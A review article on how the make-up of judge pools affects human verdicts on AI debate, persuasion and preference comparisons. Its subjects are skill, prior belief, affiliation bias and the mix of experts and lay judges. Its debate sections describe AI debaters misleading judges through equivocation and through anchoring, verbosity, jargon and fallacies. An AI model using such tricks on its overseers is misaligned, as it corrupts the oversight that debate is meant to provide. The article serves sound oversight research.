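# Audience composition and affiliation bias in human judgments of AI debate and persuasion

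## Who judges AI systems, and what their judgments measure

Much of what researchers know about AI systems comes from human judgments. Researchers ask people which of two answers is better or which AI system was right in a debate, or they check whether an AI system's argument for a policy changed a listener's opinion. A judge is anyone whose verdict on an AI output, argument or debate enters the data. The judge pool is the group from which a study draws its judges, together with the study's rules for admitting and excluding people. Pools differ in training, opinions and ties to the developer, and their verdicts can differ too.

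Expert and lay judges can differ widely on whether human or AI writing is better. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same brief to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three of the writers (never judging their own work) and five college-educated lay judges from the online platform Prolific then compared each of 150 pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. By majority vote, the writers preferred the human passage for writing quality in 82.7% of pairs, while the lay judges preferred it in 44.0%.

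The two groups read the same passages and answered the same question, so whether AI beat the trained writers depends on whose verdict counts. Any result based on human verdicts can similarly depend on who the judges were and what they knew. How much it does, and which judges would make the result trustworthy, depend first on what the verdicts are meant to measure.

### Debate, persuasion and preference

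In a debate study, the question has a known answer and the judge tries to find it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a procedure in which two AI agents give different answers to a question, then take turns offering reasons, rebuttals or warnings about a bias that might mislead the judge. A person reads the transcript and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, developers can train the agents against each other, much as they train systems to play Go. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the other replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to weigh these points but doesn't need to have thought of them. Irving and Askell hope that the best way to win is to argue for the true answer.

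Whether debate helps depends on the judge. Irving and Askell describe it as an amplifier of the judge's existing tendencies. Judges who drop a bias once someone exposes it will do better with debate than alone, but those who welcome anything that confirms their bias will reward whichever debater exploits it.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a harsh baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the design to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which many judges chose the wrong answer because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a variant called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, which is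 probably closer to what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. The judges, 507 non-experts across five experimental conditions, chose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy rising 6.9 points under debate and falling 1.3 points under consultancy.

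Researchers in such a study know the correct answers, so they can measure how often the judges are wrong. An unrepresentative pool of judges gives a misleading estimate of how accurate the protocol will be with other judges, in particular the people who would use it to supervise AI systems, even though the correct answers stay the same. Even the 41.3% starting point partly reflects recruitment, because Carro and colleagues balanced their conditions so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

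Persuasion studies have no correct answers to score judgments against, so they measure how far people's views move. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, talk by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. In this study, the attitude shift is the difference in average final agreement between the persuaded group and the control group. Elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. A later experiment by the team used behaviour as the outcome, measuring how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity.

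A persuasion study measures how much its recipients change their views. Changing one's view is not in itself a mistake, and a move towards a falsehood counts the same as any other. Recipients' sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Because the study measures the recipients themselves, replacing ordinary recipients with better-informed ones would change the population being measured without making the measurement more accurate. An unrepresentative pool yields a sound estimate for the wrong population, and the error can be large. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among recipients who started out fairly opposed to the stance (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly favourable (at the 75th), though Hackenburg and colleagues note that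 the favourable ones had less room to move.

In preference comparisons, judges choose which of two outputs they like better, and a system is scored by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Public leaderboards such as LMArena rank models from votes of this sort. These methods treat the judges' preference as the standard of quality. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) defends this view for creative writing, where what counts as good depends on the reader, and lists earlier studies in which average readers favoured AI texts and literary experts favoured human ones. On this view, neither group was wrong. An unrepresentative pool of judges therefore replaces one standard with another, and no outside fact can reveal the change. Rankings also depend on which of the collected votes are counted. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that LMArena rankings vary substantially between categories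 of prompt.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that expert judges and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons of AI answers on which each group agreed internally. This is evidence against what Jha describes as the field's implicit model, in which judges give noisy readings of a single underlying quality. Under that model, the noise would average out and different groups would converge. Agreement within a group also does not prove that its ratings are valid. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examined ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, but they varied with the article and not detectably with the system that summarised it. One set of automated scores correlated 0.55 with the expert ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Some of that gap may come from procedure, because the experts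 had a second round in which they could see one another's ratings.

In medicine, treating people's preference for a chatbot as evidence that its advice is better could do real harm. In a study in urban India, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants with more education preferred a chatbot called Verity, and those with less preferred one called Max. Some found Verity too passive because advice to rest, unlike a prescription, did not feel like treatment. These preferences show which chatbot each group will accept, but they can't settle which gives better medical advice. In a small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), the ChatGPT answers that five physicians scored as more accurate and complete tended to be the ones that ten laypeople found harder to understand.

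### Four pools, and four properties of a judge

Crowdworkers, who are paid per task through platforms such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk, are the easiest judges to find. Screening makes them less typical of the general public than they sound. Carro and colleagues admitted only native English speakers with a 95% approval rate on the platform, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon required a college education, birth in the US or UK, and a perfect record of accepted work.

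Domain experts have training or professional experience in the subject. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers on research ideas from AI models. The ranking barely changed when the analysts repeatedly dropped half the panel, so it did not depend on a few individuals. Because the panel included only researchers, the votes don't show how people outside research would have judged the ideas.

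An insider is a judge who belongs to the team, company or research community whose work is being judged. Seven judges produced the human ranking in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models. One of them was a co-author of the benchmark and cast 750 of the 2,696 votes. The team hid the models' names and sought outside votes to offset this.

The general public is often the target population, meaning the people a result is supposed to apply to, but researchers tend to study a proxy instead. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report the writing contest with a larger lay pool of 516 and call these readers "generally representative of the book-purchasing public", which is overstated given the entry rules. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. That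 sample is large, but it consists of people who read that newspaper and chose to take a quiz about AI writing.

A study has to separate several properties of judges that the name of a pool doesn't reveal. Skill is the ability to reach a correct or well-founded verdict. Prior belief is the view a judge holds before seeing any argument. Affiliation is a tie to one of the parties, and affiliation bias is the systematic shift in verdicts that such a tie causes. Knowledge of the source means knowing, or guessing, who or what produced the output, and blinding is the attempt to prevent this.

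All four factors could have influenced the 28 writers, so the 82.7% result cannot be attributed to skill alone. The writers were skilled, and they agreed with one another far more than the lay judges did (kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for the writers and from 0.07 to 0.22 for the lay judges). At least one of them had believed beforehand that writers would always be able to tell human work from a machine's. They also had ties to the human passages, which they and their fellow participants had written. Nobody told them which passages were AI-generated, but an AI detector flagged 97% of those passages, so trained readers may well have recognized many of them.

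After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, the writers who served as judges, whose ties had not changed, now preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs. Lay judges preferred it in 68.9%. The writers' reversal does not rule out affiliation bias, because ties can affect a verdict only if the judge can tell whose passage is whose, and the detector now caught just 3% of the AI passages. The writers may have changed their preference because the AI's prose improved, or because they could no longer tell which passage came from their own group. Separating these explanations would require equally trained readers who had written nothing for the contest.

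### How the mix of judges sets the result

When a study combines groups, its overall result is a weighted average:

overall result = (share of group 1 × result in group 1) + (share of group 2 × result in group 2) + …

The shares add up to 1, and the result can be an accuracy, an average attitude shift or a win rate.

The mix of experts and lay users among the judges can change which system wins, even if each group's preferences stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that domain experts prefer system A to system B 40% of the time, and lay users prefer A 65% of the time. In a pool with 20% experts, A's win rate is 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 65% = 60%. In a pool with 70% experts, it is 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 65% = 47.5%, so B wins. The two systems tie when experts make up 60% of the pool.

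A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest group results. If every group prefers the same option, as in the writing contest after the extra training, changing the mix of groups can alter the margin but not the winner. The mix can decide the winner when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%.

The shares also count verdicts, so a judge or group that supplies more of them has more influence on the result. The *WorldJen* co-author was one of seven judges, or 14% of the panel, but cast 28% of the votes. In the larger version of the writing contest, each pair from the first round had three expert judges and 19 lay judges. The odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for writing quality convert to AI win rates of roughly 27% among the experts and 57% among the lay readers. Pooling all the verdicts would give AI a narrow win, with about 53%, while weighting the two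 groups equally would give it about 42%. The researchers avoid this problem in their main results by reporting the groups separately. Their author-by-author results do pool the readers, and 21 of every 24 verdicts in those results come from lay readers.

### Why developers and regulators rely on these verdicts

Developers need human judgments first of all to train models. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes how people say which model outputs they prefer and those preferences become the training signal. The agenda assumes that outputs have a quality someone could in principle know, so the judges' role is to measure it. It lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and moral blind spots among the reasons judges may make systematic errors, which training then passes on to the model.

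According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice now requires providers of the most advanced AI models always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. It is hard to test whether a model can change people's minds without human participants, and the provider has to decide whom to recruit.

Developers also rely on human judgment when automated tests can no longer measure a model's abilities. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The outside evaluator METR examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR considered the survey too weak to support the conclusion that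 the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of its own tests and months of public use.

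## Judges' skill and knowledge in AI debate

The judge of an AI debate must decide which debater is right while knowing less than either of them. Since 2019, researchers have tested Mechanical Turk workers, university debaters, screened annotators, non-programmers and ordinary Prolific users in this role. Some groups did very well, while others did no better than chance. The judges' skill may explain the difference, and one theory of debate predicts such a split.

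### The threshold conjecture

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that if debate amplifies the tendencies a judge already has, it should work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it. They call this threshold model "only intuition" and say it is unclear which side of the threshold people are on.

The case for AI debate assumes that checking an argument is easier than constructing one. If the debaters are about equally capable, the honest one can point out the flaw in the other's argument, and a judge who recognizes the flaw will vote for the truth. Training on such judges' verdicts teaches AI debaters that false claims lose, but if the judges miss the flaws, it teaches them that false claims win.

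One way to make the conjecture measurable is to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate:

gain at skill level s = accuracy after a debate − accuracy when deciding alone

The conjecture implies that the gain is negative below some skill level and positive above it. It would be wrong, or at least useless, if weak judges gained as much as strong ones, or if the gain were often negative for strong judges. Irving and Askell mention two other ways it could fail. The middle region, where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

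Skill here means the ability to evaluate arguments, not knowledge of the subject. Irving and Askell point out that this ability might carry over to new subjects where expertise does not, and that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They hope to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who stayed more accurate than many professionals for years.

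A fair test is hard to build because the experimenters need to know the right answer, the wrong answer has to be plausible, and the judge needs something to check. The debaters also have to be skilled. If the dishonest debaters are mediocre, the honest ones will win even if a practised liar would have fooled the same judges.

Irving and Askell tried a few debates informally. In one, two debaters argued over whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal, and the layperson judging picked the dishonest debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater had no way of knowing about the misunderstanding and never cleared it up, so the wrong verdict reflected the debate's format as much as the judge's ability. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions.

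### Experiments with human debaters, 2019 to 2023

Experiments before 2025 used human debaters or AI models much weaker than those that out-argued elite human debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study. The accuracy figures from these earlier experiments are out of date, but the experiments are still worth reviewing because they provide most of the evidence on judges.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work by a team at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The team planned to show transcripts of debates, written in short free-text turns, to large numbers of Mechanical Turk workers and compare their accuracy with judges' accuracy before seeing anything and after seeing a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers rushed, even after the team screened them for ability. The team then switched to judges it considered smart and motivated, who could question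 the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

The questions came mostly from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, counterintuitive problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. A dishonest debater could say that once the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater had about 250 characters to explain this to someone unfamiliar with the physics.

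A cleverer judge would catch some of these moves, but the team concluded that the rules were the main problem. It set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes of reading, stopped running statistical comparisons between conditions, and redesigned the debate by testing it mostly with insiders. The new rules narrowed each debate to one disputed claim at a time and let debaters cross-examine each other. Barnes and colleagues therefore offer good evidence that motivated judges were not enough, but they did not measure how much better those judges were than the Mechanical Turk workers.

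Two studies in 2022 tested whether arguments help judges answer reading-comprehension questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for the correct answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with both arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without arguments as with them.

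A year later, a team at New York University got a much better result with questions from the same dataset. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories around 28,000 characters long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). They started with no real opinion on these questions, so their unaided accuracy would have been close to 50%.

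Nineteen people did all the judging and human debating. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument. At least 16 of the 19 had practice in formal debate or argument. Unlike ordinary judges, they also learned the right answer after each debate, met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, and knew the dishonest side's tricks from arguing it themselves.

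They also had a scoring rule that rewarded honest estimates. A judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1. A judge who continues twice and then gives the right answer 90% scores about −0.25, but one who gives the wrong answer 90% scores about −3.4. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. In other words, judges of consultancies were right three times out of four and would still have scored better by declaring a coin flip at the outset, because their confident mistakes cost so much.

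The judges were strong by most standards, but their mistakes still contributed to many of the wrong verdicts. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. These figures overlap because one verdict could have several causes. Michael and colleagues had no group of untrained judges, so they can't say how much of the judges' 84% accuracy came from debating experience.

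They suggest reasons why their result differs from that of Parrish and colleagues, but the judges' ability isn't one of them. Their debates could always go another round, so a debater had to be ready to defend every claim, and their judges could ask questions. The judges in the earlier experiments had 90 seconds with the full story, so they may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments.

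Later work favours the last of these explanations. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for debates of one and two turns, so adding a single turn does little. In an experiment from the same year, on the same kind of story, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. That leaves access to the story as the most likely reason arguments added so little in 2022, so the material judges have can matter as much as their skill at judging.

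### AI debaters and screened judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) achieved the first large success with AI debaters and human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4 Turbo on both sides. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and a second AI model picked the most persuasive. A tool marked which quotations came from the story. Across 953 verdicts on 47 questions, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time, on a separate set of 24 questions.

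The judges came from Pareto, a platform that finds annotators through referrals. The researchers trained 30 of them and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with other annotators and explained their verdicts well. They deliberately did not select on accuracy, because debate is meant for supervising AI when nobody knows the right answer. The 21 were still careful readers, and they judged practice questions for weeks before the main test. Some of their 88% accuracy presumably comes from the selection, but the nine who were dropped did not judge the final debates, so there is no comparison group.

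Debaters' mistakes led to more wrong verdicts than judges' mistakes did. In the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had chosen poor quotations 67% of the time, and the judge had misread or overlooked something 25% of the time. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy fairly well. They were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

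Khan and colleagues also came closest to testing the threshold conjecture directly, by giving the same debates to AI judges of different ability. GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo however strong the debaters were, and debate's advantage over consultancy grew with the judge's ability. But the weaker models also did better with debate than with no arguments at all, so if there is a threshold, all of them were above it. The closest result to harm was that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second round of longer debates, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed high.

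Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Both gained 28 points, but debate eliminated a larger share of the human judges' mistakes (70%) than of the AI judges' (54%). Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, which used a much stronger debater, found a sharper difference, with people correcting their judgments through debate while weaker AI models did not.

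In both reading-comprehension studies where debate succeeded, the judge's only disadvantage relative to the debaters was not having read the story. Researchers at New York University then tried to create a larger gap by asking people who could not program to judge debates about code. Each judge saw a short function and an input, and used a debate or a consultancy to decide which of two outputs the function would produce. The judges were five Pareto workers who knew the format well from taking part in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

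The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong output on easy questions. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and both sides made too many mistakes. Without a persuasive liar, judges did so well in consultancy that the pilots could not test whether debate protects them from one. Judges also made little use of the search engine provided, visiting fewer than one website on average. The pilots provide almost no evidence about whether non-experts can judge experts, but they show that a study can have suitable judges and still fail to test their judgment.

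### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

A good result can hide how little judging people did. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people chatting with an AI model, with no opposing debater, answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. Many took this as a sign that fairly ordinary people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model.

In *Confirmation bias*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people whose final answer was right had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those whose answer was wrong (5.6). Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right, and people who sent none did best. One might expect the opposite if careful cross-examination had produced the gains. The researchers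 suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

This is an inference from message counts, and harder questions probably attract more messages whatever strategy people follow. The pattern was also absent for questions about long stories, which participants could not have known in advance. But the strategy can produce the original result without any skill at evaluating arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of those and on a share u of the others. Then:

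model alone = k × m + (1 − k) × u

person and model together = k + (1 − k) × u

A person working with the model outscores the model alone by k × (1 − m), where k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy on those questions. In an invented example, a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of those questions and 60% of the rest. The model alone scores 63% and the pair scores 72%, which looks like successful oversight. If a stronger model is right on 99% of the questions the person knows and 90% of the rest, it scores 92.7% alone and the pair scores 93%. Almost all of that model's errors are on questions where the person accepts its answer, and these are the errors that oversight is meant to catch. Harder questions also reduce k, so the benefit disappears as both k and 1 − m shrink.

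Recchia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which 192 people from Prolific answered difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who also saw a one-turn debate, with an AI-written argument for each option, reached 73%, which was not distinguishable from the model alone. The debate may have stopped people from rejecting correct answers, but it did not help them catch the model's mistakes.

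Studies that assign sides largely prevent judges from succeeding by deferring to the AI. In consultancy, a judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right only half the time, and in a debate there is no single adviser to agree with. These studies therefore measure judging skill more cleanly, but they are less like ordinary use, where the AI is usually right and the temptation to defer is strong.

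### Rhetorical manipulation and debate experience

The threshold conjecture assumes that a capable judge will not reward empty rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this assumption with 369 judges from Prolific. The judges lived in many countries, were fluent in English and had a perfect approval rate on the platform. Each read one debate between two AIs about a detective story with a known culprit. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had most often blamed. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent any. The judges never saw the story, and they earned an extra 50 cents for choosing correctly.

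In most of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical manipulations:

- *Anchoring*: the debater keeps organizing its argument around the facts it stated at the start.
- *Verbosity*: the debater argues at greater length than it needs to.
- *Jargon*: the debater uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the reasoning.
- *Fallacy*: the debater relies on a flawed form of argument, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.

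Each of the four stories had one unmanipulated debate, plus two versions of each of the four manipulations on the true side and two on the false side, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

Manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The researchers estimated this shift with a model that predicts how often judges choose the side that speaks first. The model predicts 69.3% when that side uses the manipulation and 52.0% when its opponent does, and the shift is half the difference.

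The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, and there was no sign that they differed from one another. With about 75 judges per manipulation, the study could not reliably detect effects of this size. Its results support the claim that the manipulations, taken together, influenced judges, but do not show which ones did.

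The raw counts show a less consistent pattern than the model does. In debates without manipulation, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 66.9% when the first speaker used a manipulation and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Manipulation therefore seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. This difference may be noise, because only 72 people judged an unmanipulated debate, but the average gain of 8.6 points doesn't describe either case very well.

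The researchers also had six AI models judge each manipulated debate beforehand, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a typical attempt at the same tricks might have less effect. But a debater trained against human judges would also keep the tricks that work, and it would make far more attempts.

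Liu and colleagues asked their judges about their experience and report in an appendix that those who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate and no more resistant to the manipulations than those who had not. Judges who said they were familiar with the particular bias in their debate followed it just as often as everyone else. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not, but one result at p = 0.048 among so many comparisons is weak evidence that such familiarity hurts.

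This is the most direct evidence so far on whether debate experience makes someone a better judge, and it is hard to reconcile with the success of the New York University debaters. It is not a strong test, though, because the judges rated their own experience, and reporting some past debating is very different from spending a season on a university team followed by months of feedback.

The 30% of judges who could say afterwards which side had used manipulation were less likely to have voted for that side (48% against 63%). They were no more accurate about the culprit, perhaps because discounting a manipulative argument is a mistake when the side making it is right.

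The reported counts give an accuracy of about 52% overall and 37 out of 72 in the unmanipulated debates, so judges were close to guessing even without manipulation. Very confident judges were no more accurate, unlike the confident judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Since nobody judged the cases without a debate, the study can't show whether debate helped or harmed accuracy. The innocent suspect was included because so many readers had wrongly chosen that answer, so people deciding alone might well have scored below 50%.

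Speaking order looks like a bigger problem than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues read this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the true side spoke first in every debate on two of the stories and second in every debate on the other two, so the stories with the truth first may have been easier. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

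### How much the judges explain

The debate studies differ in more than their judge pools, and those other differences may help explain why trained or screened judges appear to rank above ordinary Prolific users.

| Study | Judges | What judges had to go on | Debaters | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Smart, motivated judges | Arguments about physics | People | Unreliable, short of the 90% target |
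| Parrish and colleagues | People who had not read the full text | Arguments and 90 seconds with the story | People | No better than without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly university debaters | Arguments and quotations | People; GPT-4 | 84%; 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 screened annotators | Arguments and verified quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 Prolific users | Arguments drawing on the story's facts | AI models | About 52% |

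The same pool of judges can be much more accurate on some questions than on others. Among the judges in the detective study who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, a wider gap than the one between the screened annotators and the Prolific users. Accuracy can also depend on the debaters. Khan and colleagues' human judges became less accurate in debates when weaker models replaced GPT-4 Turbo.

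The closest comparison between the pools comes from debates in which GPT-4 argued about stories from the same collection. The university debaters and researchers judged 78% of 87 such debates correctly. Khan and colleagues' annotators were right at least 86% of the time in an early trial that used a version of GPT-4 and did not select for persuasive arguments. If debating experience mattered most, the university pool should have been right more often. The difference could easily be chance, and the studies used different prompts and rules. The AI debaters in the university study also kept repeating quotations they had already used. Still, nothing here suggests that a pool of competitive debaters has a large advantage.

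Differences between individuals within a pool are better evidence, because the task and the debaters stay roughly constant. Michael and colleagues estimated how much their judges varied in skill after allowing for chance. Converted to percentages, their estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time in human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below about 79%. In consultancy with an AI adviser, the figures are roughly 97% and 52%. The consultancy estimate is rough because it rests on 76 consultancies, but Khan and colleagues also found that their judges varied more in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some were much better than others at recognizing when an adviser was arguing for the wrong answer.

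This is hard to reconcile with the conjecture that debate acts as an amplifier, which should widen the gap between good and bad judges. In both studies, an opponent helped the weaker judges by pointing out what a lone adviser would have hidden. But both studies compared debate with consultancy, while the conjecture is about judges who would otherwise decide alone. Neither team measured how well each judge did unaided, so these experiments don't test whether debate makes the weakest human judges worse.

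## Judges and audiences who already hold a view

The judges in the story-reading debates started with no real opinion about the answer. Most people already have opinions on vaccines, gun laws or public spending, and those opinions can shape their verdicts even when they evaluate arguments well.

A judge who knows nothing about a true-or-false claim gives it a probability of about 50%, while a judge with a prior belief might give it 85% or 10%. A good argument may be enough to inform the first judge, but the second also needs a reason to revise an existing belief.

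Prior belief also differs from affiliation. An IBM employee with no opinion about preschool funding may still want IBM's machine to win a debate about it. Experimenters can separate the two by having the debaters swap sides, because a judge swayed by prior belief will keep favouring the same conclusion, while one swayed by affiliation will keep favouring the same debater.

### Biased assimilation

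Biased assimilation is the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view readily and to look hard for faults in evidence against it. The classic demonstration, by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979, did not involve AI. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing.

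The students also said that reading the two studies had made their views more extreme. This second finding is weaker because the researchers asked them how much their views had changed instead of comparing their views before and after.

People are not always wrong to rate unwelcome evidence lower. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims About Which They Hold Prior Beliefs* describes two possible causes. Readers may be protecting a belief that matters to their identity, or they may be sensibly using what they already know to judge whether a new claim is plausible.

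Judges' prior beliefs can reasonably have a large effect on how they rate evidence. Suppose two judges agree that studies of a certain kind are right 80% of the time, and one such study finds that a claim is false. A judge who had given the claim a 90% chance of being true should now give it 69%, and so think the study is probably wrong. A judge who had given it 10% should now give it about 3%, and so think the study is almost certainly right. Neither has reasoned badly, though they rate the study very differently, and both now think the claim is less likely to be true. Two equally reliable studies with opposite results should cancel out and leave both judges where they began, so becoming more extreme after reading both would be a sign of bias.

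*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) compared the influence of prior belief with that of the argument itself. In three experiments, people recruited through Prolific stated their beliefs about eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated the quality of one argument for each. The good arguments offered relevant statistics or causes, while the bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popularity.

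*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that people rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but favoured arguments they agreed with by a wider margin. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was about three times as large as the effect of quality. In the second, half the participants were asked for their beliefs only after they had rated the arguments, which made no apparent difference. The three-to-one ratio depends on the materials, though. Worse bad arguments would have increased the measured effect of quality, and milder political claims would probably have reduced the effect of belief.

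The third experiment, which had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, is the most informative. For each topic, the researchers arranged essentially the same sentences in different orders to make a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning. Sensible caution about surprising evidence can't easily explain this, because the evidence was the same in both versions.

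Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found that 840 UK adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, found that in online debates, readers' political and religious ideology mattered more than the debaters' language, which earlier studies had credited with changing readers' minds.

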